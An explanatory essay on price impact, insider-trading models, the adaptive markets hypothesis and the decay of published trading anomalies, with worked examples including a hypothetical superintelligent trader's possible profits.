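When insiders trade only once, the noise traders lose almost as much to two of them as to one. Competition matters much more when trading is repeated. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that equally informed insiders who trade over many rounds reveal most of what they know very quickly, because an insider who waits for a better price will find that the rivals have already traded. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, the price reflects all of their information immediately and their profit disappears, whereas a single insider earns twice as much by trading continuously as by trading once.

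That result holds only if the insiders have the same information. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) describes a later model, by Foster and Viswanathan, in which each informed trader has a different noisy estimate of the share's value. A trader whose rivals have different information still has a monopoly on whatever they don't know, and in Kyle's framework that monopoly makes the information valuable.

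### How far large orders move real prices

In Kyle's model, an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. In real markets it moves the price only about 1.4 times as far. Large investors usually split a purchase into many small orders, and researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder. Its average effect on the price is close to

price impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

where Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the amount traded in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) and Y is a constant near 1. If Y is 1 and σ is 2 percent, buying 1 percent of a day's volume raises the price by 0.2 percent, and buying 4 percent raises it by 0.4 percent. This is the square-root law.

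Most of the early evidence came from the trading records of particular firms or groups of investors, which gave exponents between 0.4 and 0.7, where 0.5 is an exact square root. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, had records for every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They estimated the exponent for each liquid share in each half of the period, and the 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489. When they applied the same method to simulated orders that followed an exact square root, the estimates were too low by a similar amount. Correcting for this bias raised the average to 0.500. The exponent was also about 0.5 for the 1,293 active traders they examined individually.

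The constant Y averaged 0.842 in Tokyo, but Sato and Kanazawa measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest price. For a price that moves like a random walk, that gap is about 1.6 times the standard deviation, so Y would be about 1.3 if volatility were measured by the standard deviation, as is more usual. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) reconstructed 1,012 metaorders in Apple shares from anonymous records and found that a square root fitted their impact far better than a straight line. He estimated a lower Y of 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for mixing up different traders' orders.

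Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, point out that the law conflicts with Kyle's prediction of linear and permanent impact, and that none of the many proposed explanations for it is generally accepted. One possibility is that large orders don't cause the price change. Traders whose forecasts cover a longer period may buy more, and the price may then rise because the forecast was right. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who chairs the investment firm Capital Fund Management, argues in *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact* that the Tokyo results rule this out, because the law holds for informed and uninformed traders alike. But the Tokyo data identify accounts without recording what the traders knew. The results are therefore good evidence that ordinary trading moves prices in this way, but weaker evidence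 about a trader with exceptional information.

### The best size for an order

The square-root law lets a trader calculate how much to buy. Suppose the trader expects the price to rise by a fraction m once some news comes out. Impact builds up along the same square-root curve while the trader buys, so the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final impact, and the expected profit is

Q × (m − ⅔ × Y × σ × √(Q / V))

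Profit is largest when the final impact equals m, so the trader should keep buying until the price has risen by the expected amount. The best order size is V × (m/Yσ)², which earns an average of a third of m per dollar traded.

For a share with a daily volume of $1 billion, a volatility of 2 percent and Y equal to 1, a trader who expects a 0.5 percent rise should buy $62.5 million, for a profit of about $104,000, or 0.17 percent of the money spent. This assumes that the trader can sell at the new price without moving it. If selling costs as much as buying an equal amount, the best order falls to $15.6 million and the profit to $26,000. Halving Y would quadruple the profit.

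If the expected rise doubles to 1 percent, the trader buys four times as much and makes twice as much on each dollar, so the profit is eight times as large, about $833,000. Under Kyle's linear impact, with λ unchanged, it would be four times as large. A forecaster who could foresee much bigger price changes than other people could would have a great deal to gain if the square-root law kept holding.

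The order for the 1 percent rise is a quarter of the day's volume, and an expected rise of 2 percent would call for an order equal to the whole day's volume. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write that researchers typically observe the law in orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume. Sato and Kanazawa counted orders on different days as separate metaorders and excluded days on which the exchange's price limits or circuit breakers took effect. Their data therefore leave out campaigns lasting weeks and some of the days on which prices moved most.

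*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) argues that price impact grows with the square root of trade size when trades carry little short-term information, and becomes more nearly proportional to size when the information is strong relative to the impact. Bonart also expects the square-root law to fail once a trader has pushed the price of a typical share perhaps 0.5 to 2 percent from where it would otherwise be. Bouchaud and colleagues dispute how he derives the law, but the shift toward proportional impact fits some earlier measurements.

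Finally, the law may depend on how other traders respond. In *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated a market of many interacting traders, based on Tokyo data. They found that the law holds only if some traders split their orders and others keep supplying new offers as the old ones run out. If a buyer scared sellers away, the price could rise much more steeply.

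### A trader whom nobody has recognised

Kyle's market makers know how good the insider's information usually is, but not what the insider has learned. Suppose they expect an insider whose signal explains 4 percent of the variance in value, but face one who knows the value exactly. They set λ for the weaker insider, so 100,000 shares move the price by 20 cents, instead of the dollar they would if the market makers expected a fully informed insider. The better-informed trader therefore places orders five times as large as under the higher λ and averages $500,000 per round. That is five times what the same trader would earn if the market makers expected one so well informed, and 25 times what the weaker insider earns.

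Noise traders lose only $20,000 of this, because the price moves little against them. The market makers lose the other $480,000. They would soon notice, because the insider typically orders about 500,000 shares and they expect total orders of around 140,000.

A more patient trader could avoid giving such an obvious sign by placing orders of the same typical size as the weaker insider's, about 100,000 shares. The distribution of total orders would then be exactly what the market makers expect. The trader's average profit would fall to $180,000, still nearly twice what a recognised insider with perfect knowledge makes. The market makers would lose $160,000 per round, and those losses would be the only sign that something was wrong. They might also find it hard to work out who was responsible. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that attributing anonymous trades to the right traders would take implausibly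 good signal processing. But market makers can protect themselves without identifying the trader, by raising λ for everybody.

Kyle's limit of ½ × σu × σv assumes that market makers understand the insider's ability. A trader far better than any they have traded with could exceed it on its first trades, and would have good reason to hide its ability.

### When other people stop trading

Adverse selection is the loss that others risk when they trade with someone who knows more. Market makers charge for it through the spread, the gap between the price at which they sell (the ask) and the price at which they buy (the bid). Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, explain that dealers set the ask to allow for what they will learn if the next customer buys.

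Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $8 or $12. Informed customers know which, while the others buy or sell at random. If 5 percent of customers are informed, a purchase is slight evidence that the share is worth $12. A dealer who wants to break even must ask $10.10 and bid $9.90. If half the customers are informed, the prices are $11 and $9. If all of them are, the dealer must ask $12 and bid $8, and an informed customer gains nothing by trading.

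The uninformed customers may leave well before that point. Suppose 20 of 100 customers are informed, so each trade costs an uninformed customer 40 cents a share. If 40 of the other 80 would pay at most 30 cents, they leave. A third of the remaining customers are now informed, so the cost rises to 67 cents. If the last 40 uninformed customers would pay at most 60 cents, they leave too, and the market closes.

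This cannot happen in Kyle's model, because noise traders place the same orders however much they lose. The insider's profit therefore grows without limit as σv grows. If noise traders halved their orders whenever σv doubled, the profit would stay the same.

An insider can also have ordinary reasons to trade, such as hedging a risk. In *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns* (Bhattacharya and Spiegel, 1991), outsiders are willing to trade with an insider who wants to hedge, but they refuse once her informational motive outweighs her hedging motive. Bhattacharya and Spiegel prove this for all the strategies they consider, including complicated ones, so she cannot restore trade by finding a better trading rule. Trade stops here because the outsiders expect to lose, whereas in Grossman and Stiglitz's sixth theorem it fades because almost everyone comes to agree with the price.

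A vastly better-informed trader could therefore earn less in a market where everybody knew it was present than a moderately well-informed one does today. How quickly other traders would leave is uncertain. Some noise traders, such as people who must sell shares to pay the rent, have little choice and will accept a wide spread. In an anonymous market, the others may not know they are losing to a particular trader.

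### Could a superintelligence get rich on one large share?

People who discuss superintelligence online sometimes claim that it could have earned far more than 20 percent a year between 2010 and 2020 by trading the shares of a single large company. In percentage terms, such a return requires surprisingly little accuracy. If a share's daily volatility is 1.5 percent, its average move up or down is about 1.2 percent. A trader who bets the whole account on the right direction every day multiplies it by about 20 in a year, before costs. Being right on 53.5 percent of days is enough to earn 20 percent a year.

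If such forecasts are possible, the share price is not efficient relative to the superintelligence. But how much it could make depends on how much other people trade. Suppose the share has a daily volume of $1 billion, Y is 1, and the trader opens and closes a position every day. Even a trader who always gets the direction right pays for price impact twice. With a position of $100 million, a tenth of the day's volume, the two costs come to 0.63 percent, leaving a profit of 0.56 percent. That is about $560,000 a day, or $140 million a year. Larger positions add little, since the best one by the same formula is 16 percent of daily volume and makes about $160 million a year.

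A profit of $140 million is a 140 percent return for a trader with $100 million and a 1.4 percent return for one with $10 billion. A trader who starts with $10,000 can earn very high percentage returns, at least until compounding makes the account large enough for price impact to matter.

A small edge is worth much less in dollars than its percentage return suggests. A trader with a small account who is right on 55 percent of days would make about 31 percent a year before costs. But the trader's expected gain per day is a tenth of what perfect foresight would give, and under the square-root law the best possible profit is a thousandth of what perfect foresight would give, or about $160,000 a year from this stock.

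Weekly forecasts may earn a trader more money than daily ones, even though they make a small account grow more slowly. Knowing only the direction of each week's move would multiply a small account by less than four in a year, compared with 20 for daily forecasts. But weekly moves are larger, and the trader pays for price impact less often. If the square-root law also holds for positions of a tenth of a week's volume, perfect weekly forecasts would earn about $320 million a year from the same share, more than twice as much as daily ones. That position would be half of an average day's volume, well beyond the range in which researchers have tested the law.

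## How do edges arise and vanish in an adaptive market?

A trader who could predict each week's move in a large company's share price would keep earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year from it only if nobody else learned to do the same. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, built a theory around that kind of learning. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), he treats traders as creatures adapting to an environment and expects market efficiency to rise and fall with the competition among them.

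Lo assumes that people can't work out the best strategy and don't try to. They settle for whatever seems good enough and develop rules of thumb by learning from their mistakes. A trader whose rule keeps losing money changes it or leaves the market. When conditions change, a rule that used to work can fail badly and make the trader look irrational. Lo prefers to call such behavior "maladaptive". A fish flopping on dry land looks foolish, but the same movements in water would help it escape a predator.

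Andrew Lo calls a group of market participants who behave alike, such as pension funds or market makers, a species. How much information prices reflect depends on how many participants compete, how much profit is available, and how fast participants adapt. Many traders compete for small profits in ten-year US Treasury notes, so that market is highly efficient. The market for Italian Renaissance paintings is less efficient because few people compete in it and the possible profits are large.

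If markets are adaptive, the reward for taking risk should change over time, because it depends on who is in the market and what they have lived through. Profitable opportunities should keep appearing, and traders should use them up. A strategy that has stopped working may work again. Lo's example is risk arbitrage, buying shares in companies that are about to be taken over. It earned little after takeovers became rarer in 2001, and he expected it to recover when takeovers picked up again. He also expects that survival will matter more to traders than maximising profit, and that they will have to keep innovating to survive.

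Grossman and Stiglitz describe an equilibrium in which nobody has a reason to change strategy because everyone already knows what research is worth. In Lo's theory, traders learn this by making or losing money, and conditions may change before they finish learning. Mispricing pays for research in both theories, but only Grossman and Stiglitz's specifies how much mispricing there should be. The laboratory traders who kept buying information at a loss, even with practice, don't fit either theory well.

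### How selection can favour odd behaviour

If competition removes bad rules, the survival of strange ones needs explaining. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) offers an explanation using a model without a market. Each creature lives for one generation and makes one choice, a or b. In 60 percent of generations, every creature that chose a has three offspring and every creature that chose b has none. In the other 40 percent, the outcomes are reversed. Each creature chooses a with probability f, and its offspring inherit f.

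A creature that wants as many offspring as possible on average should always choose a, which gives 1.8 against 1.2 for b. But a family that always chooses a dies out the first time conditions favour b. A large family with mixing rate f multiplies by 3f in a generation that favours a, and by 3(1 − f) in one that favours b. Because growth compounds, the family that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. With m offspring for a correct choice and a probability p that conditions favour a, this is

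log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which equals zero when f = p. So the family that chooses option a 60 percent of the time grows fastest, by about 53 percent a generation. Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching, and have seen it in people guessing the tosses of a biased coin.

The wrong strategy can look far better for a long time. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated the same choice with p = 0.75, starting with ten creatures of each type. By generation 13 the family that always made the likelier choice had 15.9 million members, about 500 times as many as the matching family. In generation 14 conditions changed, and no member of the larger family left offspring. By generation 25 the matching family had 174 million members.

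The result assumes that the same conditions hit every creature at once and that the penalty for a wrong choice is severe. If each creature faced its own independent conditions, those that always chose a would grow fastest, at 80 percent a generation. If a wrong choice left one offspring instead of none, the general formula in *The Origin of Behavior* gives a best mixing rate of 70 percent in the 60 percent example. If it left two, every creature should always choose a.

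A crash that hits every fund with the same strategy resembles the shared conditions in the model, so the model is a reasonable account of how rules that look foolish could survive. But it doesn't include crowding, since a creature that chooses *a* has three offspring however many others choose *a*. It therefore can't explain why a profitable strategy stops being profitable, which requires a model with prices.

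### What happens when money follows a strategy

In *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (2002), J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who worked at the trading firm Prediction Company, compares a trading strategy to a species and the money invested in it to the species' population. Speculators are like animals, and people who bring money into the market for reasons other than speculation, such as reducing a risk, are like plants. Yi-Cheng Zhang's *Toward a Theory of Marginally Efficient Markets* (1999) describes a similar relationship between speculators and producers, whose trades create the patterns that speculators exploit.

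Speculators also create opportunities for each other, so edges can arise without any news about a company. When a large investor splits a purchase into small orders to reduce price impact, the orders create a short trend that someone else can follow. In Farmer's model, simple value investors buy when a share looks cheap, and their trades create price patterns that a fast trend follower can exploit.

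To see how they disappear, suppose that a share regularly rises by a fraction π on a certain day. A trader buys c dollars' worth the day before and sells after the rise. In Farmer's model, as in Kyle's, an order moves the price in proportion to its size, here by c/L, where L measures the market's liquidity. If other traders don't react, the profit is

c × (π − c/L)

If the rise is 1 percent and L is $1 billion, the best position is $5 million, which earns $25,000 and leaves a rise of half a percent. A position of $10 million, twice the best size, earns nothing because the trader's own buying moves the whole rise to the day before. Farmer reports from experience that even the best traders can easily misjudge the best size by a factor of two.

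If nine traders find the pattern and each maximises their own profit, Farmer's equations give each trader a position of $1 million and a profit of $1,000, and a price rise of 0.1 percent remains. In this model, a market becomes efficient when many traders discover the same pattern or when one trader carelessly invests too much.

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with three strategies: value investing, trend following and noise trading. Each strategy's return falls as its own wealth grows. Near the point where all three earn the same return of about 2 percent a year, each extra percentage point of the market's wealth in trend following lowers that strategy's return by about 0.19 points, compared with 0.11 for value investing and about 0.01 for noise trading.

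At that point, each of the three strategies also gains when either of the others grows. Scholl and colleagues explain that too much money in one strategy distorts prices, and the other two profit from the distortion. But when value investors hold more than half of the wealth, trend followers gain at their expense.

### Why the approach to efficiency is slow

A strategy can't attract much money until people believe that it works, and luck makes that hard to judge. Investors measure a strategy's quality by its return-to-risk ratio, the average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. If the ratio is S, the years needed to distinguish the strategy from luck, at the usual standard of two standard deviations, are roughly

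(2/S)²

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which Farmer says practitioners consider good, takes four years to confirm statistically. Accumulating enough money to eliminate the edge also takes time. A fund that starts with $1 million and earns 25 percent a year needs about 30 years to reach $1 billion, or about 10 years if new investments help it double every year. Farmer concludes that markets take years to decades to become efficient.

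Small advantages take much longer to prove. Scholl and colleagues calculate that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio 0.1 higher than the S&P index's would need about 400 years. In their simulations, strategies' shares of wealth were often still more than 20 percent away from the efficient point after 200 years. A 30-fold change in how strongly money followed past profits hardly affected how quickly they approached that point, but changing the amount of noise did. In the model, then, the market is slow to become efficient mainly because noise makes it hard to tell which strategy is better.

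Chance also creates new mispricing. When value investors lose money through bad luck, they have less left to pull prices back towards value. In one 200-year simulation, changes in the three strategies' wealth accounted for a third of the variation in mispricing.

These estimates apply to slow learners. Traders in the simulation don't invent or copy strategies, and Farmer assumes that investors wait for a track record. A trader who understands why a pattern exists can act on it much sooner.

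### Lo's 132 years of share prices

In the simulated market, the autocorrelation of returns, which measures how well one period's return predicts the next, disappears when trend followers hold about 40 percent of the wealth. Their share keeps changing, so the autocorrelation does too. Lo had already looked for this kind of variation in real prices by calculating the autocorrelation of monthly returns on the S&P Composite Index over a moving five-year window, using data from January 1871 to April 2003. If prices were a random walk, the autocorrelation would be close to zero, but it rose and fell in what he described as cycles. By this measure, the market was more efficient in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s.

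Much of this movement could be noise, so it may be only weak evidence against the view that markets grow steadily more efficient. An autocorrelation estimated from 60 months has a typical error of about 0.13. The period contains 26 non-overlapping five-year windows, and even if the true autocorrelation had always been zero, the highest and lowest of 26 estimates would usually differ by about 0.5. Neighbouring overlapping windows share 59 of their 60 months, which turns random errors into slow waves that look like cycles.

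Monthly figures for the nineteenth century are averages of prices within each month, because nobody compiled a month-end index at the time. Averaging makes neighbouring returns look correlated even when prices move at random. If the average covers every day of the month, the false autocorrelation is about 0.25.

Real changes in predictability would also have been hard to exploit. With a true autocorrelation of 0.2, last month's return explains only 4 percent of the variation in this month's. A trader who knew the autocorrelation in advance could still have earned a respectable return-to-risk ratio of about 0.7 before costs, but discovering it from prices would have taken about eight years, longer than Lo's window.

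The record also lacks data on the factors that are supposed to drive efficiency, since nobody counted the competitors in 1890 or measured how fast they adapted. Farmer's equations are the ones biologists use for predator and prey populations, which can oscillate in regular cycles indefinitely. Scholl and colleagues found that these equations approximate their own market poorly, and they consider it an open question whether real markets oscillate this way.

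### Can anything refute the hypothesis?

Critics can fairly complain that the adaptive markets hypothesis is vague and hard to refute, and that its supporters fit it to events afterwards, because Lo names the causes of efficiency without saying how to measure them. If a profit lasts, a defender can say that few traders were competing for it. If it disappears, the defender can say that traders adapted, and if it comes back, that the environment changed. Researchers have repeated Lo's moving-window exercise in many markets, including bitcoin, and often count changing predictability as support. This is weak evidence, because estimates of predictability would change from window to window even in a perfectly efficient market.

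Nobody can test the efficient-market hypothesis on its own either, since every test also needs a model of risk, but that doesn't make Lo's hypothesis any easier to test.

A better reply is to make the theory more precise. Lo and Ruixun Zhang's 2024 book, also called *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, combines the evolutionary models in one mathematical framework and extends them to topics such as risk aversion and mutation. These models make specific predictions that could be wrong. For example, the binary-choice model predicts that probability matching should give way to always making the likelier choice as the penalty for a mistake shrinks. Brennan and Lo acknowledge that experiments don't always find matching, and use this prediction to explain why. But an experiment that contradicted the prediction would count against a theory of how behaviour evolved, and wouldn't weaken the claim that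 profitable strategies fade.

Researchers can test that claim if they name the cause in advance. A strategy's profit should fall after its method becomes public, and fall faster if the method is easy to copy. Several studies have measured this decay. Farmer's model makes the same prediction and quantifies the effect, so at present the ecological models support the idea of fading edges better than the evolutionary ones.

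### When algorithms do the adapting

*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) suggests that when AI does most of the trading, prices reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, published the paper in August 2026. (The hypothesis has the same initials as Lo's but makes a different claim.) One program may value a share by reading transcripts of earnings calls, and another by analysing past prices and trading volume. If their valuations differ by more than the cost of trading, someone can profit, even though all the information is public.

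Simonian argues that language models have made it so easy to look for patterns that the scarce skill is now telling real ones from false ones. Someone who tests 10,000 worthless signals at the usual 5 percent significance level will find about 500 that seem to work. If several firms find the same false signal, their trading can move prices enough to make it look real for a while.

A standard correction is to demand stronger evidence when testing more ideas. For 10,000 tests, the strictest common version requires a result about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, instead of the two required for a single test. A strategy with a return-to-risk ratio of 1 then needs about 21 years of data instead of four. A trader who tests only ten well-chosen ideas needs about eight years. An AI system that understood companies and markets better could gain more from having fewer bad ideas than from testing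 more ideas.

Simonian concludes that cheaper analysis may make some markets less efficient, whereas in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper research makes prices more informative. The two claims can be reconciled, because traders who act on false patterns are noise traders, and anyone who could recognise their mistake would profit from their losses. It is uncertain whether enough traders could recognise it. Simonian also points out that developers keep updating language models, so a signal that depends on one version may disappear before anyone has enough data to test it.

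He also gives a formula for how an edge that comes from analysing text might fade:

edge after t years = initial edge × e^(−dt) × (1 − adoption)

Here d is the rate at which the market learns the pattern, and adoption measures how much money uses similar AI methods. If d is 0.3 and adoption has reached 30 percent after three years, about 28 percent of the edge remains. These inputs are illustrative, and Simonian's own curves come from a simulation. The crowding term also seems too weak. It depends on the ratio of money in AI strategies to the value of the whole market, and even at a ratio of one, crowding would remove only 76 percent of the edge. In Farmer's example, $10 million was enough to remove an edge entirely.

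### A participant that adapts faster than everyone else

Lo's hypothesis sets no upper limit on ability. In Brennan and Lo's 2012 paper, intelligence means any correlation between a creature's choices and the option that turns out better. If intelligence doesn't reduce the number of offspring, creatures with perfect foresight take over the population. That reduction is the only thing that limits intelligence in the model. Under the hypothesis, a superintelligent trader would be another species in the market, and each of its edges would fade as others copied it.

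A fast trader can replace edges as they fade. Suppose it finds ten new patterns a year, and each earns $1 million in its first year, after which the profit falls by a quarter each year. The trader's income rises and levels off near $40 million a year. If rivals learn to copy so quickly that each pattern's profit falls by three-quarters each year, that income drops to about $13 million, and the trader would have to find 30 patterns a year to keep it near $40 million. The theory includes no estimate of how many patterns there are to find.

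If rivals can't copy the trader at all, its edges may not fade. In Farmer's model, a single trader who maximises profit leaves half of each pattern in place, while nine equal traders leave a tenth. A market with one trader far ahead of the rest could therefore stay less efficient than one with many traders at that level.

Farmer considers a "super-agent" that knows every other trader's strategy and wealth, and so could simulate the whole market and profit from the result. He says that none can exist because good traders keep their strategies secret, and he notes that its program would have to be at least as complex as all the others combined. A second super-agent that knew about the first could also profit from it. These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could have complete knowledge of a market, but a trader doesn't need complete knowledge to have an edge. Farmer expects traders to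 infer something about each other's strategies, and to need ever more complicated strategies of their own just to keep up.

Selection could also be fast. The 400-year estimate applies to a tiny advantage, but by the same formula, a trader with a return-to-risk ratio of 4 could show in three months that it wasn't merely lucky. Investors would want to give it money, and other traders would have an early warning that someone was beating them.

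The trader's success would also reduce the wealth of those it profits from. In the simulated market, value investors' yearly return falls by about 0.27 points for each percentage point of wealth that noise traders lose. In Farmer's equations, speculators as a group tend to lose money to market makers, so without dividends or new money from outside, their capital would eventually run out. Once a dominant trader had taken most of the others' wealth, its yearly trading gains would depend mainly on how much new money people kept bringing in.

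## How fast do real edges disappear, and who keeps one?

Trading firms rarely reveal their strategies, so outsiders can't watch them fade. Academic journals do reveal strategies, and each article carries a date. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used those dates to measure how much a published edge shrinks. They collected 97 characteristics that earlier studies had linked to a share's later return, such as its recent price rise or its price relative to the company's sales. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that should do best and short-selling the fifth that should do worst. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less.)

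The average strategy earned 0.58 percent a month, or about 7 percent a year, during the years the original researchers studied. Its return was 26 percent lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

### Telling luck from learning

A strategy's return can fall because its past was lucky or because investors have learned to copy it. Researchers test many ideas and tend to publish the ones that did well, so the average published strategy had some luck on its side. That luck doesn't continue after the study's data ends, and investors can't copy a strategy until they hear of it. On average, 56 months passed between the last month of data and publication. Few investors knew about the strategies during that time, so McLean and Pontiff attribute most of the 26 percent fall to luck. The other 32 points were lost after publication, which this kind of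 luck can't explain.

Some traders read drafts before an article is published, so copying may also explain part of the earlier fall. Luck therefore explains at most 26 percent, and copying explains at least 32 percentage points.

If the returns had been fair pay for risk, publication should not have changed them, because investors who understand a risk still want to be paid for it. Other changes after publication also suggest that investors were copying the strategies. Trading in the shares involved increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares that the strategies sell. Each strategy's returns began to move more closely with those of other published strategies, as they would if the same funds were trading all of them.

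McLean and Pontiff found a fall of 53 percent after publication, even when they compared each strategy with the others in the same month. That comparison helps separate the effect of publication from that of much cheaper trading, which may have weakened all the strategies together over these decades.

For two years after publication, returns stayed about where they had been just before the article appeared. In the third and fourth years, they were more than 0.4 points a month below their original level. The shortfall was only 0.2 points in the fifth year and averaged 0.34 points after that. These yearly figures are noisy, but they don't suggest that the typical strategy's returns keep shrinking to zero.

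The remaining return was about 0.24 percent a month, or 3 percent a year, before trading costs. It was larger for strategies using shares that are expensive to trade or risky to hold, so a fund might keep little of it. There were exceptions to the average decline, such as momentum, which returned more in the years after a famous 1993 article about it than it had before.

### A fall that statistics would predict

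Even an honest researcher with a real discovery should expect its returns to fall. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, start from the belief that a new strategy probably earns nothing beyond the pay for its risk. A good record should raise that estimate, but only part of the way to the recorded return. In the simplest case, the true returns of candidate strategies vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the record measures a strategy's return with a standard error of s. The best estimate is then

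expected future return = recorded return × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The average strategy in McLean and Pontiff's data had a return about 3.55 times its standard error, so s was roughly 0.16 percent a month. If τ was 0.28 percent, returns should have dropped by about a quarter as soon as the original data ended, even if nobody traded on the strategies. The formula predicts no further drop at publication, so it can explain the 26 percent drop but leaves copying as the explanation for the further 32 points.

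Jensen and his colleagues also tested how many published strategies were real. Of the 153 they built, 82.4 percent had reliably positive returns after adjusting for exposure to the market. An earlier study by Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang found 35 percent. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. The rate rises from 35 to 55.6 percent with a longer sample and small changes in how the strategies are built, and to 61.3 percent after dropping strategies that their discoverers had not found significant. Adjusting for market risk raises it to 82.4 percent. A common correction for testing many ideas at once would lower that to 75.6 percent, but Jensen and his colleagues prefer a model in which similar strategies, and the same strategy in 93 countries, count as evidence for each other.

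Kelly and Pedersen work at AQR, an investment firm that may use strategies of this kind, as the article discloses. The result is good evidence that most published patterns weren't accidents, but weaker evidence that anybody can still make money from them, because the returns are measured before trading costs.

### Why the same edges survived abroad

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, followed 241 strategies in 39 countries from 1980 to 2015. They found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States, even though an article in an American journal is just as public in the other 38 countries. In the United States, the strategies' returns dropped by 62 percent if every company counted equally and by 66 percent if large companies counted for more.

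In the main foreign markets, the strategies still earned about two-thirds of their original American returns after the period covered by the original studies. Luck can't easily explain this, since a pattern that existed by chance in American data should be missing elsewhere. Jacobs and Müller conclude that most of the patterns were real and that traders caused most of the American decline, including the part before publication that McLean and Pontiff attribute mainly to luck.

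Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2018. They studied 36 strategies based on company accounts and found that risk-adjusted returns were about 60 percent lower both before and after the original sample period. Publishing a strategy can't reduce its returns in earlier decades, so this is strong evidence that luck inflated these strategies' original returns. The foreign results cover a much wider set of strategies, and luck could explain up to about a third of the original returns there. Luck therefore probably matters a good deal for some kinds of strategy and less for the average one.

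The foreign results matter more than the argument about luck for judging how fast edges decay. Anyone could read about these strategies, yet they kept working outside America, so publication removes an edge only if somebody is able and willing to trade on it. Jacobs and Müller blame barriers that keep investment funds out of foreign markets. When they looked only at large companies, or at strategies that had paid equally well in America and abroad, they sometimes found a decline in the major foreign markets too, though it was usually smaller than the American one.

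Their main sample includes companies worth as little as $10 million. A fund that bought 1 percent of a company that size would invest $100,000, hardly enough to justify an analyst's time. Some edges may last because they are too small to be worth pursuing.

### Currency rules that stopped working

Lo's theory implies that profits fade as traders learn, and perhaps that complicated strategies outlast simple ones. *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis: Evidence from the Foreign Exchange Market* (Neely, Weller and Ulrich, 2009) tested both ideas by applying currency-trading rules from older studies to the years after those studies' data ended.

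The simplest rule is the filter rule. A trader with a 1 percent filter buys a currency once it has risen 1 percent from its latest low and sells once it has fallen 1 percent from its latest high. Under a channel rule, a trader buys when the price rises above its highest level over a set number of past days. Other rules came from statistical forecasting models or from a genetic program, which creates new rules from the most successful old ones.

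| Rule | Original period | Return a year | Later period | Return a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent filter | 1976–1990 | 8.5% | 1991–2005 | −1.1% |
| Channel rules | 1982–1990 | 5.7% | 1991–2005 | 1.9% |
| ARIMA forecasting model | 1979–1987 | 7.1% | 1987–2005 | 3.0% |
| Genetic program | 1981–1995 | 2.9% | 1995–2005 | 0.2% |
| Markov switching model | 1983–1998 | 6.2% | 1999–2005 | 2.9% |

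The returns are averages over several currencies, after trading costs and in excess of interest. Filter rules were no longer profitable by the early 1990s. Their earlier profits were probably not due to chance, because a study with data ending in 1980 had found similar profits, and many of its rules kept making money afterward.

The evidence that complexity protects an edge is weaker. The genetic program, one of the most complicated methods, lost nearly all of its return. For most of the complicated rules, currency returns vary too much for the researchers to rule out either that the profit had stayed the same or that it had disappeared. Channel rules seem to have kept some of their profit, but they are hardly more complicated than filters.

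Obscurity may have helped channel rules, since the article on them drew few citations and traders may have paid them less attention. News about filter rules also spread slowly, according to Neely and his co-authors. Jeffrey Shafer, who had reported profits from filter rules in 1976, told them that prominent economists refused to believe the results. The best-known article on filter rules came out in 1986, and Neely's team found only four citations of it before 1992. The profits disappeared at about the time the number of hedge funds rose sharply. If that timing isn't a coincidence, the edge lasted until enough people believed in it and had both the money and the permission to trade on it.

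### Skilled managers whose investors gain nothing

A falling percentage return doesn't always mean that an edge has faded, as Peter Lynch's record at Magellan showed. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained how a manager can have lasting skill while investors in the fund earn no more than they would from an index. Investors can't see skill, so they judge it from past returns and move their money to managers who have done well. As a fund grows, its trades move prices more, which lowers its percentage return. Money keeps arriving until investors expect the fund to do no better than an index.

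Suppose a manager charges a 1 percent annual fee and can beat the benchmark by 5 percent with a very small fund, but each additional $1 billion lowers the whole fund's return by one percentage point. Investors add money until the fund reaches $4 billion, when it beats the benchmark by 1 percent before the fee and matches it after. The manager collects $40 million a year. A less able manager, who could beat the benchmark by 3 percent with a very small fund, ends up with $2 billion and collects $20 million. Investors earn the same return with either manager, so the better one can be identified by the size of the fund but not by investors' returns.

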